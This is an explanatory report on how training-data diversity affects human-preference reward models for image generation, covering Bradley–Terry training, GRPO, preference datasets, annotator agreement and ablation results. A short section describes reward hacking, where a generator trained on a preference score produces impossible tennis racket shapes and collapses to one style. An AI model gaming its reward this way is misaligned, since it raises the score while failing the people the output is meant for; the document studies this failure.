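# How the diversity of training data affects human-preference reward models for image generation

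## What a human-preference score is and how it is used

A human-preference reward model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and an image and returns a preference score, a number that estimates how much people would like that image for that prompt. Researchers train these networks on people's choices between images, then use the scores where asking people would be too slow or expensive. Well-known examples from 2023 are ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 (short for Human Preference Score v2). HPSv3 followed in 2025 and HPSv3++ in June 2026.

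Developers use human-preference scores to compare image generators and to train them to score higher. Training can expose errors in the score because it pushes a generator towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including images unlike any that people have judged. Much of the work on newer reward models has therefore gone into making their training data more varied, with more kinds of prompts, more image generators and a wider range of image quality.

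### From a choice to a number

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two images and a label recording which image a person preferred. For example, *HPSv3* (2025), by Ma, Shui and colleagues, uses the test prompt "an armadillo on a bicycle in the rain". A generator, meaning a model that makes images from a text prompt, starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture for each starting noise. One picture might have lovely evening light and a convincing armadillo but no rain, while another has the rain but a bicycle whose front wheel grows into its frame. If a person picks the first picture, the label records that choice.

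The pairs in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak et al., 2023) come from users of a web app, who write their own prompts, see two images and either choose one or declare a tie. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023), paid annotators instead ranked four to nine images per prompt. A ranking of nine images without ties yields 36 pairs.

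Nobody in either procedure gives the network a score to copy. The scores come from fitting a rule to the choices, and the rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It makes the chance that people prefer image 1 to image 2 depend only on the gap between their scores r₁ and r₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

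Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which people preferred image w to image l, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

If the half-trained network scores the evening-light armadillo 2.0 and the rainy one 1.0, the gap is 1, and the model puts the probability that people prefer the evening light at sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. The person did prefer it, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. The loss would have been 1.31 if the person had picked the rainy picture. Training pushes on the gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.27 here and would have been 0.73 for the rainy picture. The network therefore changes most on pairs where it confidently disagrees with the label, including pairs that were labeled carelessly.

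Kirstain and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each image. If the two images' scores differ by 1, a tie adds 0.12 to the training loss, and it adds zero only when the scores are equal.

Some papers describe the loss as Bradley–Terry and others as a divergence between predicted and actual preferences. HPSv3 (Ma et al.) shows that, for pairs with a clear winner, both reduce to log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w)), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected images. HPSv3's network also outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score. The preference probability is then averaged over both images' distributions, which softens the effect of inconsistent labels. On four test sets, this raised pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred image scores higher, by only 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points. Reward models differ mainly in their networks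 and data.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the scores of both armadillo images would not change the result, and a score of 10 has no meaning by itself.

### Three designs

Every design starts from a backbone, a vision-and-language network that other researchers have already trained on large collections of images and text, and adapts it to predict human preferences. The backbone is needed because even a million preference pairs would provide little data for teaching a network to recognise uncommon subjects, such as armadillos.

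PickScore and HPSv2 measure the similarity between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the text and the image. Both models are fine-tuned from CLIP, which has one encoder for text and another for images. The score is the inner product of the two embeddings times a constant, and fine-tuning moves the embeddings so that preferred images lie closer to their prompts. Training takes little compute. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight graphics processors. The design's weakness is that it compares the prompt and the image only after encoding each one separately. In the version that Wu, Hao and colleagues built for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), each embedding has only 1,024 numbers, and the text encoder accepts no more than 77 word-pieces.

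ImageReward combines text and image earlier. Its backbone, BLIP, extracts features from both, and cross-attention combines them before a small network, the scoring head, turns the result into one number. Xu and colleagues found that the model overfitted quickly, meaning that it fitted its training pairs at the expense of new ones, and that freezing part of the backbone improved the results.

HPSv3 keeps the scoring head but replaces the backbone with Qwen2-VL, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model that processes the prompt and image jointly. The score is r = f(E(image, prompt)), where E is the backbone and f is the head. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes the same design with a newer backbone, Qwen3-VL. When Ma and colleagues held the training conditions fixed and swapped CLIP for Qwen2-VL, accuracy on their own test set rose by more than thirteen points. A good deal of a newer model's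 lead over an older one may therefore come from the backbone, which makes the effect of the training data harder to judge.

### What the number stands for

The person who chose between the armadillo images had to weigh the light, the missing downpour and the broken wheel, but the label records only which image they chose. A preference score therefore mixes looks, fit to the prompt and coherence, in proportions that depend on the annotators and their instructions. Ma and colleagues asked annotators to judge all three. Wu and colleagues told annotators to put the better-looking image first when looks and fit to the prompt conflicted badly. PickScore was trained on the choices of users who had no such instructions and picked the images they preferred. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often favoured more attractive images than plain CLIP did, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the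 prompt".

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of reduction compression, because it turns many values into one number and quite different outputs can end up with the same score. A handsome armadillo in dry weather and a dull one in the rain might both score 9.4, and nobody could tell from the score which of the two it was.

A high score does not mean that an image is factually accurate or safe. Annotators compare an image with its prompt and with another image but do not check it against the facts, so a well-drawn diagram of the heart can win even if its valves are in the wrong place. Ma and colleagues warn that their prompts may miss specialised fields such as medicine. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate harmlessness alongside fit to the prompt and fidelity, but ImageReward is trained on the overall ranking, where harmlessness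 is one consideration among several. The three criteria for HPSv3 do not include harmlessness.

Wu and colleagues describe HPSv2 as a model of people's average preferences, so its score does not represent any one person's taste. The average is a sensible target for a benchmark but less useful to someone who dislikes what most people like. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits a separate reward to each of 631 users of the Pick-a-Pic app and tests it on 50 of that user's own choices.

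### Ranking generators and picking images

Preference scores were first used to compare image generators. A developer runs several generators on the same prompts, scores every image and averages the scores for each generator. This method displaced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real photographs and ignores the prompts. Kirstain and colleagues had people rank images from nine generator configurations on 100 photo captions. Win rates from PickScore, their preference model, had a correlation of 0.917 with the human win rates. FID had a correlation of −0.900, so it ranked the configurations almost in reverse. They attribute this to the generator settings people prefer, which produce vivid images that look less like ordinary photographs.

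A broader test used 14,000 choices by users of the app, covering 45 generator configurations. The correlation between a model's ratings and the users' was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for the first version of HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for plain CLIP. Some of PickScore's lead may come from its training on choices from the same app, though on different prompts.

A score can also be used to pick the best of several images. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts, using five starting noises and twenty ways of adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. For each prompt, they kept the image with the highest PickScore. People preferred it to an ordinary single output of the same generator 71.4% of the time. The HPSv3 paper uses its score twice, first to choose the generator that suits a prompt and then, over several rounds, to choose the best image as the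 starting point for the next round.

Selecting images by score can find only what the generator already produces. It is also inefficient to generate a hundred images and keep one. Xu and colleagues gave this inefficiency as their reason for training the generator directly on the score. Their method traces the score's gradient back through one late step of image generation and uses it to update the generator.

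### Training a generator with GRPO

Much recent work uses a different method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs only the scores and not their gradients. GRPO came from work on language models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. In May 2025 two groups applied it to image generation, in *DanceGRPO* (2025) and *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes explosive growth since then, including into video, speech and 3D models.

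1. Take a prompt and have the generator make a group of images from different noise.
2. Score each image with the reward model, whose own weights stay fixed.
3. Compute each image's advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Change the generator so that the steps leading to images with positive advantage become more probable and those leading to negative ones less so, with a cap on the size of each change.
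5. Repeat with new prompts and fresh images from the changed generator.

The fourth step requires the generator's own steps to have probabilities. In many current generators they don't, because the starting noise fully determines the path to the final image. Liu and colleagues added a little randomness along the path without changing the overall distribution of images. They also saved time by using 10 steps per image in training and the usual 40 afterwards.

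If four armadillo images score 8, 9, 10 and 13, their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantage formula gives them −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Four others score much closer together, at 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.5, but dividing by their standard deviation of 0.187 gives the same four advantages. If the scores obey the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the best image to the worst about 99% of the time in the first group and about 62% of the time in the second. GRPO nevertheless reinforces the best image in each group equally. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out the same bias in language models, where questions with little variation among the answers get larger advantages. A reward model for this kind of training therefore has to get small differences right among images that one generator made for one prompt.

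Most runs also include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case the generator's current output from its output before training. Training maximises the score minus a constant times this divergence. A larger constant keeps the generator closer to its original output, and a constant of zero removes the penalty. Because the penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones, developers have to tune it. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty also lengthens training.

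### Two ways for training to fail

Reward hacking occurs when a generator's score rises but what people value in its images does not improve to match, or gets worse. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Janus-Pro on several rewards, including a preference score from the HPS family. The trained generator produced tennis rackets in shapes that no racket could have. A person would notice this fault immediately, but the rewards did not reliably penalise it.

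Mode collapse is the narrowing of a generator's outputs to a few similar, high-scoring images. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without a KL penalty, the images converged on one style, and different starting noises produced almost the same image. Each image still did well on automatic quality measures. The collapse is visible only when several images are compared, and a reward model scores them one at a time. Liu and colleagues count mode collapse as a form of reward hacking, but it is useful to keep the two terms separate, because a generator could in principle collapse even if the reward model judged every single image correctly.

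### Five axes of data diversity

More varied preference data might help with some of this, but "varied" can mean at least five things.

The training data can vary in five ways. Prompts differ in subject, length and style, from a caption for a kitchen photograph to "a galactic eldritch squid towering over the planet Earth", which a Pick-a-Pic user typed. Generators also differ, and images from the same one share traits that a network can wrongly learn to score as quality. Wu and colleagues used several generators because earlier datasets relied mainly on Stable Diffusion and its variants. Image quality varies too, and Ma and colleagues use the term "wide-spectrum" for data that ranges from poor generated images to strong ones and good photographs. Annotators may be hobbyists, contractors or artists. Finally, the criteria differ, since a dataset can record one overall choice or separate judgements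 of, for example, beauty and fit to the prompt.

The way a dataset pairs its images also matters. A cross-generator pair compares images from two different generators, and one is often obviously better. A same-generator pair compares two images from one generator, as GRPO does. The dataset behind *HPSv3++* consists entirely of same-generator pairs from one strong generator, Qwen-Image, partly because the dataset's makers suspected that pairs with large gaps in capability encourage reward hacking. It has separate labels for beauty and for fit to the prompt, and its prompts cover more than twenty kinds of scene. Its criteria are more diverse than those of the HPSv3 data it extends, but taken alone it has no diversity of generators.

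## What the preference datasets contain and whose choices they record

Between 2023 and 2025, preference datasets grew from about 137,000 pairs to more than a million. Their makers widened the range of prompts, generators and image quality, but did far less to widen the range of people choosing between images. In the largest dataset, both annotators and pairs were screened in ways that favour agreement.

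The table below compares six datasets along the five axes. Three date from 2023: ImageRewardDB, which was used to train ImageReward; Pick-a-Pic, used to train PickScore; and HPDv2 (Human Preference Dataset v2), used to train HPSv2. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MHP (Multi-dimensional Human Preference). The other two, HPDv3 and HPDv3++, were used to train HPSv3 and HPSv3++.

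| Dataset | Size | Prompts | Generators | Image quality | Annotators | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB (2023) | 136,892 pairs | 8,878 from Stable Diffusion users | Mainly Stable Diffusion | Generated images only | Trained contractors | One overall ranking, after separate ratings |
| Pick-a-Pic (2023) | 583,747 training pairs | 37,523 from the app's own users | Stable Diffusion and close relatives | Generated images only | 4,375 app users | One choice, ties allowed |
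| HPDv2 (2023) | 798,090 choices | About 108,000: simplified user prompts and photo captions | 9, but only 4 in the training data | Weak early generators to ordinary photographs | 57 contractors | One overall ranking |
| MHP (2024) | 918,315 pairs | 66,389 in seven balanced categories | 9, but only 6 in the training data | Generated images only | 198 crowd workers, three annotators per pair | Beauty, detail, fit to the prompt, overall |
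| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.17M pairs | User prompts and photo captions in 12 categories | 16 | Weak early generators to strong ones and good photographs | 9 to 19 screened annotators per new pair; single users for Midjourney | One overall choice |
| HPDv3++ (2026) | 212K pairs | 185K in more than 20 categories | 1 (Qwen-Image) | One strong generator | Human annotators, with two automatic judges as a filter | Separate choices for looks and for fit to the prompt |

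### Datasets from 2023 and 2024

For ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues used an algorithm that compares prompts by meaning to pick 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and images from Stable Diffusion users. The images came from the same collection, so the generators hardly varied. Annotators flagged problematic prompts, and inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. After two months, the team had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts.

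Pick-a-Pic records the choices of a more varied group of people, but its images come from a similarly narrow set of generators. Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, capped each user's number of interactions and banned people who judged implausibly fast. Every image came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a variant of Stable Diffusion XL, or Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, which is a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. The team varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly a generator follows the prompt, so the images differ more than one would expect from so few generators.

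Pick-a-Pic's prompts are less varied than their number suggests. Wu and colleagues found that prompts appearing more than 50 times made up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the entries. Kirstain and colleagues had reduced the effect on PickScore by weighting each pair in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appeared. The dataset has since grown, and *FestDPO* (2026) lists 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts in the second version.

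Wu and colleagues built HPDv2 partly to correct a bias in what users type. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention the art website ArtStation. A generator that never saw those words in training cannot respond to them. The team therefore had ChatGPT reduce each prompt to one plain sentence. For example, a prompt for a hyper-realistic "renaissance oil painting" of the goddess Isis in the style of two named artists became a request for a regal depiction of Isis. The rewriting made the results easier for annotators to judge, but it also removed some of the variety in how people ask for pictures.

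HPDv2 contains photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and images from nine generators, some of which are of an older type called generative adversarial networks. Five of the nine generators appear only in the test data, to test whether a reward model can judge images from unfamiliar generators. One contractor ranked each training group of four images, which yields six pairs per group, while ten contractors ranked each of the 400 test groups.

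To balance the subjects in MHP, Zhang and colleagues sorted prompts into seven categories, such as characters, scenes and animals, and had GPT-4 write more for the categories that had too few. This raised the total from 52,057 prompts to 66,389. The images are less balanced across generators. KOLORS, the company's in-house generator, made 211,707 of the 607,541 images, or 35%, while the three older generators reserved for testing made 4,000 in total. A fifth of the pairs compare images from the same generator. Annotators scored every image from 1 to 5 on beauty, detail, fit to the prompt and overall quality, so the data can record when a more beautiful image fits the prompt less well, for example because it has the wrong number of boats.

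### How HPDv3 was made

Ma and colleagues criticized HPDv2 for including no generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0 and for using photographs too ordinary to represent the top of the quality range. HPDv3 keeps 327,763 images from HPDv2 and adds photographs and images from Midjourney and other generators, for a total of 1.08 million images.

For the photographs, the team collected about five million images from the internet. The open-source model they first considered for scoring the images' visual appeal strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 annotated images. They kept the top-scoring 10% within each category instead of using a single cut-off, because some subjects, such as products, score lower than others however good the photograph is. This left 57,759 photographs.

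A vision-language model wrote a caption for each photograph, and several generators made images from the caption. Annotators could then compare, for example, a photograph of a cow in a field with images generated from its caption. The captions are much longer than most prompts people type. The cow's caption mentions the stripe on its nose, its two small horns and its floppy ears.

Fifteen generators made about 371,000 new images for HPDv3. Roughly 271,000 came from newer systems such as FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The other 100,000 came from older systems, including GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 1.1, which extend the low end of the range of image quality. The sixteenth generator is Midjourney, a commercial system popular with artists. On its Discord server, users type a prompt, receive four images and pick one. Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 of these images along with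 the users' picks. Midjourney supplies about 31% of the images in HPDv3, and the photographs about 5%.

HPDv3 has 12 prompt categories, from characters and architecture to food and science. Ma and colleagues matched the category proportions in JourneyDB, a public collection of Midjourney prompts and images, whereas Zhang and colleagues had evened out their categories. An even split gives a reward model more examples of rare subjects, but matched proportions are closer to actual use. Here that means use of Midjourney, whose customers may want different pictures from those an advertising agency or a school would request. Ma and colleagues also avoided the repetition found in earlier datasets. No prompt in HPDv3 has more than 50 images, whereas ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 each have prompts with more than 100.

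Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each new pair, but each label from Midjourney records only the choice of the person who typed the prompt.

### The mixture that trained HPSv3

HPSv3 did not learn from HPDv3 alone. The supplement by Ma and colleagues lists a training mixture of 1.52 million pairs:

- 652,000 pairs of real and generated images from HPDv3
- 350,000 pairs chosen at random from Pick-a-Pic
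- 250,000 pairs from HPDv2
- 150,000 pairs from Midjourney users' choices
- 120,000 pairs chosen at random from ImageRewardDB

At most 43% of the mixture, the 652,000 pairs in the first line, could have had 9 to 19 annotators each. Most of the other pairs have only one person's judgement.

Ma and colleagues put the HPDv2 portion through an extra filter. They assembled a "golden" set of high-quality examples by hand, trained a filtering model on it and used that model to choose pairs from HPDv2. They also repeated some of the golden examples during training to give them more influence. The team's own selection therefore partly determined which HPDv2 labels were kept.

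HPSv3's training data includes most of ImageRewardDB and well over half of the original Pick-a-Pic, so in any comparison with older reward models, its results reflect those older datasets as well as the new photographs and generators. This mixture has more varied annotators than HPDv3 alone, because it adds the choices of thousands of hobbyists who judged images for their own prompts.

### HPDv3++ and its two labels

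HPDv3++ draws on about 185,000 prompts. A vision-language model filtered out noisy or ambiguous ones, and Qwen-Image generated six images per prompt, more than 1.1 million in all. Annotators compared two of the six at a time. Six images allow 15 pairs, so the 212,000 labels in the finished dataset cover only a small part of the possible comparisons.

Each comparison is labelled for either fit to the prompt or looks. Fit to the prompt covers whether the right objects are present, with the right attributes, positions and lettering. With separate labels, the evening-light armadillo from the earlier example could win on looks while the rainy one wins on fit to the prompt. Looks is still a broad category. *HPSv3++* defines it to include anatomy, clear faces, physical common sense and the absence of obvious signs of AI generation, as well as colour and composition. An armadillo on a bicycle with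 a melted wheel should therefore lose on looks, even if the light is lovely.

Group leaders inspected the annotators' work, and technical staff made spot checks. Two automatic judges, the general vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B and HPSv3, then scored each pair. The team discarded a human label only if both judges disagreed with it. They call this rule conservative, but it removed about a third of the labels for fit to the prompt (from 145,000 to 95,000) and more than a quarter of those for looks (from 164,000 to 117,000).

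Many of the discarded labels were probably careless clicks. Others may have been correct where both judges were wrong, and a successor to HPSv3 would have learned most from those. The filter also makes the dataset easier for HPSv3-like models to predict, because every remaining label matches at least one judge's choice.

### How often people agree

People who see the same two images often choose differently. If a share p of them prefers the first image, the chance that two people picked at random agree is

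agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two randomly chosen people comparing the same pair of images would agree 50% of the time if opinion splits evenly, 68% if it splits 80 to 20, and 82% if it splits 90 to 10. Agreement of 60% is therefore not far above the 50% minimum.

In ImageRewardDB, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs on average. If opinion divided in the same way on every pair, the split would be about 78 to 22. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement for HPDv2. For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues instead measured how well outside judges could guess the choice of the user who wrote the prompt. The judges scored 68.0% under a rule that gives half credit for some ties, and random guessing scored 56.8%. Differences in taste explain only part of the shortfall from 100%, since the judges also did not know what the user had hoped to see.

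How often annotators agree depends heavily on which images they compare. In HPDv2's test data, they agreed 93.1% of the time when choosing between images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator. They agreed only 62.1% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2, which are closer in quality. Including more comparisons between images of very different quality can therefore raise a dataset's average agreement, even if its annotators' tastes are as varied as before.

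Ma and colleagues report average annotator agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2, and take the difference as a sign of better annotation in HPDv3. But 59.9% is far below the 78.1% that HPDv2's creators found. Only the test groups in HPDv2 have more than one annotator, so both HPDv2 figures presumably describe the same choices, and the two teams must have calculated agreement differently. Even if 59.9% is correct for the method used, HPDv3 contains bigger differences in image quality, and its annotators passed a stricter test. Either could raise agreement without making any individual judgement more careful.

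### Varied images and similar judges

For the stricter test, 20 professional artists annotated 600 pairs and reached 80% agreement. Each candidate annotator saw 20 of these pairs and had to match the artists' answers on at least 16.

If each answer is independent of the others, the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing such a test. Someone who agrees with the artists on 90% of pairs passes about 96% of the time, but the chance falls to 63% at 80% agreement and 24% at 70%. The test therefore keeps out nearly everyone who clicks at random, since they would pass less than 1% of the time, but it also keeps out many careful people whose taste differs from that of the artists.

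Other teams also screened their annotators. Zhang and colleagues disqualified recruits whose trial annotations differed greatly from the majority's, and 198 of the 210 took part. Wu and colleagues hired 61% of applicants after a trial. They were more lenient about differences in taste, since an applicant who disagreed with the checkers could still be hired by giving good reasons.

HPDv3 then adds a second filter, on pairs. Ma and colleagues trained only on annotated pairs for which the annotators' confidence reached about 95%. Confidence can differ from the share of annotators who agreed. In one example in the supplement, eight of nine agreed and the confidence was 0.98. The supplement also illustrates nine pairs, five of which fall below 0.95. These are not a random sample, but they suggest that the filter removes more than a few pairs. The pairs with the highest confidence had 9 or 10 annotators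 and those with the lowest had 19, so the team seems to have kept asking more people until the answer was clear or the limit was reached.

Filtering makes sense because a few careless choices can disproportionately harm training. Clear cases are also the natural starting point for a benchmark of average preference.

The drawback is that the filter drops two different kinds of contested pair. In one, the images are about equally good, and people choose almost at random. In the other, the images appeal to different people, as when half the annotators love saturated colours and the other half find them garish. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55-to-45 split would have trained the network to keep the two scores about 0.2 apart, while a 95-to-5 split calls for a gap of about 2.9. A network trained mostly on one-sided pairs sees few examples of small differences and almost no evidence of where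 tastes diverge. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that annotators struggled to agree on subjective prompts and that this limits HPDv3 as a benchmark for such cases.

The mixture restores some of the contested material through Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney, where one user's choice is enough to label a pair. Those labels do not show whether others would have disagreed, so the network can distinguish an unusual taste from a common one only by averaging over many similar pairs.

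### What the annotators were told and who they were

Ma and colleagues gave their annotators a written guideline that tends to favour appearance. They asked annotators to consider fine detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, and then choose the image they preferred. They also told them to ignore image size and warned, "do not only consider the text and image correlation". An annotator who followed this guideline could reasonably choose the armadillo without the rain. In the two cases for which the supplement gives timings, people took an average of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds, which leaves little time to check a long caption against two pictures.

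The HPDv3 supplement gives conflicting accounts of the annotators. In one passage, 56% were women, 89% were between 18 and 40, and the largest group was aged 21 to 30. The same passage lists students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers among them and presents this mix as a strength. According to the limitations section, however, the team did not collect or use information about annotators' age, ethnicity, professional expertise or cultural background. The team may have known the make-up of its workforce but never linked it to individual choices. Either way, the group was young, and HPDv3 cannot show whether older people would have chosen differently.

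For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues published the sex, age, education and employment status of their 57 contractors, 37 of whom were between 25 and 35, but they did not record which contractor made which choice. Pick-a-Pic does not provide these details about its users. It does attach an anonymous identifier to each user's choices, so researchers can study individual users' choices.

### How much judgements differ between people

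*Personalize at Test Time* uses those identifiers to measure how far one user's taste departs from the average. Its method starts with about 500 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood, and compresses them into 50 dimensions. A network gives every image a score on each dimension. The reward for user u is then a weighted sum,

r_u = λ_u · s(prompt, image)

where s is the list of 50 scores and λ_u is that user's own list of weights. The weights come from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the user's past choices.

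An average score misses a substantial amount of predictable taste. Personal weights predicted about 77% of users' held-out choices, compared with about 70% for a single set of weights for everybody with the same kind of scoring network. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points in every group of users, including those with only 11 to 20 past choices to learn from.

The result has two weaknesses. First, all 631 users had made at least 61 choices, so they were enthusiasts. Second, the app keeps the winning image on screen for the next comparison, so a user's training and test pairs may share a prompt or even an image. Unless the split kept all pairs from the same prompt together, the personal weights could reflect what a user wanted from one prompt as well as their lasting taste.

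The same experiment also used the personal rewards to steer a generator. Judging from a profile of the user's earlier choices, GPT-5.5 chose the personalised images over ordinary ones 63.0% of the time. PickScore scored the personalised images higher 47.6% of the time and HPS 52.0%, so these measures of average taste hardly registered the change. The users themselves did not judge the images, so the reliability of the 63.0% figure depends on how well GPT-5.5 predicted their preferences.

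Differences between demographic groups look smaller, at least in the best-designed recent study, which measured judgements of harm rather than preference. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated the harmfulness of about 50 images, shown with their prompts, on a five-point scale. Between 20 and 30 of the groups rated each of the 1,000 images.

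Overall reliability was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It would probably be higher for ordinary images, because the team chose images that had divided earlier raters. The differences between groups were statistically significant but modest. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, women gave a higher rating than men with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest age band compared with the oldest.

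Differences between groups were clearer when raters were grouped by a combination of traits than by a single trait. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that a group's members agreed with each other more than with other raters. Black raters as a whole scored 1.12. Black raters aged 18 to 27 scored about 1.4 and those aged 28 to 43 about 1.3, while most other combinations stayed close to 1. A dataset that balanced age and ethnicity separately could still include very few people from the groups with the most distinctive views.

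Cultural differences can be harder to capture in a rating. *Back to the Communities* (2025) asked people from several countries to assess generated pictures of life in their own culture. In the South Korean group, only the youngest participant called several images demeaning, objecting to how they depicted double eyelids and reinforced a harmful emphasis on appearance. A majority vote would have erased this objection, although one person's reaction is weak evidence of a generational difference. Irish participants gave relatively positive emotional ratings to pictures of families, but their comments described small slights that added up, such as the alcoholic drinks in many of the pictures.

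## Does more varied training data predict human choices better?

Reward models with more varied training data predict people's choices more accurately on the tests their developers chose. The main evidence comes from the HPSv3 supplement, where Ma and colleagues trained the same network on four collections of preference pairs. But HPSv3's lead over older reward models is far smaller on independent tests, some of which use much newer image generators.

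### One network, four sets of training data

Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's Qwen2-VL network separately on HPDv2, ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic and the full HPSv3 mixture. They then measured each version's pairwise accuracy, in percent, on held-out pairs from four sources.

| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
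| ImageRewardDB | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPSv3 mixture | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The network trained on the mixture predicts human choices best on every test. On the first three, the next best is the network trained on the test's own dataset, which has the same kinds of prompts, images and annotators as the test. The mixture network leads it by 1.3 percentage points on ImageReward, 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic and 3.1 on HPDv2. On HPDv3, where no single-source network was trained on the test's own dataset, the mixture network leads the best of them by 10.3 points.

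The mixture's small leads are impressive because it contains only about 60% of Pick-a-Pic's original training pairs and less than a third of HPDv2's. If the single-source networks were trained on the full datasets, the network trained on the mixture beat them with less of the most relevant data, so pairs from other sources must have improved its predictions. The HPDv2 result is weaker evidence for this, because Ma and colleagues had filtered the mixture's HPDv2 pairs for quality.

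How well a network trained on one source predicts choices in another depends on the test set. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, the networks trained on HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB both score 6.2 points lower than the one trained on Pick-a-Pic. On HPDv2's, all three single-source networks score within 2.1 points of each other. HPDv2's test set includes comparisons between strong and very weak generators, which a network could learn to get right from almost any preference data.

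### What the experiment cannot separate

The 10.3-point lead on HPDv3 has at least four possible causes, and variety is only one of them.

The most obvious alternative explanation is overlap between the training and test data. The HPDv3 pairs in the training mixture have the same prompt sources and annotation procedure as the test pairs, and most of the same generators. Only two generators in the test data, CogView4 and PixArt-Σ, are missing from the training data, and each has 400 test images. A network could therefore become much more accurate on the test just by learning, for example, how HPDv3's annotators tend to judge FLUX.1-dev against Kolors.

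The mixture is also much bigger, with about eleven times as many pairs as ImageRewardDB and nearly twice as many as HPDv2. Size alone can help. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from competing generators, and saved copies of the model during training. They then used each copy to train a generator in the same way, alongside rewards for following the prompt. With the copy trained on 10,000 pairs, the generator beat its original version in 53.7% of comparisons. The figure rose to 60.7% with 100,000 pairs, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with 5.6 million. All the copies learned from the same source, so greater variety of sources cannot explain the improvement. However, an AI model judged the comparisons, and each result comes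 from a single run.

The new HPDv3 pairs also have cleaner labels than the older datasets because of the confidence filter, and cleaner labels could raise accuracy even if the images and prompts were no more varied.

The published ablation lacks two runs that would have helped. The first would train a network only on the 652,000 HPDv3 pairs, which would show whether the older datasets contribute anything on the HPDv3 test. The second would compare narrow and varied training sets of the same size, with equally clean labels, on a test from a source that supplied no training pairs.

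### The same data with a weaker backbone

When Ma and colleagues replaced Qwen2-VL with CLIP under the same training conditions, accuracy on HPDv3 was 63.5%, lower than the 65.3% they report for the published HPSv2, which was fine-tuned from CLIP on HPDv2. The more varied data did not help CLIP on this test. On the other three tests, the new CLIP model scored 3.3 points below HPSv2 on ImageReward and 1.0 point below it on HPDv2, and matched it on Pick-a-Pic.

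Combining the two ablations gives the following accuracies on the HPDv3 test.

| Backbone | Trained on HPDv2 | Trained on the HPSv3 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3 (published HPSv2) | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 66.6 | 76.9 |

Compared with HPSv2, a stronger backbone trained on the old data gains 1.3 points, while the old backbone trained on the new data loses 1.8. Using the stronger backbone and the new data together gains 11.6 points. The benefit of more varied data therefore seems to depend on a backbone that can use it. One plausible reason is that HPDv3's captions are long. The text encoder in CLIP, the old backbone, processes only the first 77 word-pieces of a caption, and extra training cannot change that limit.

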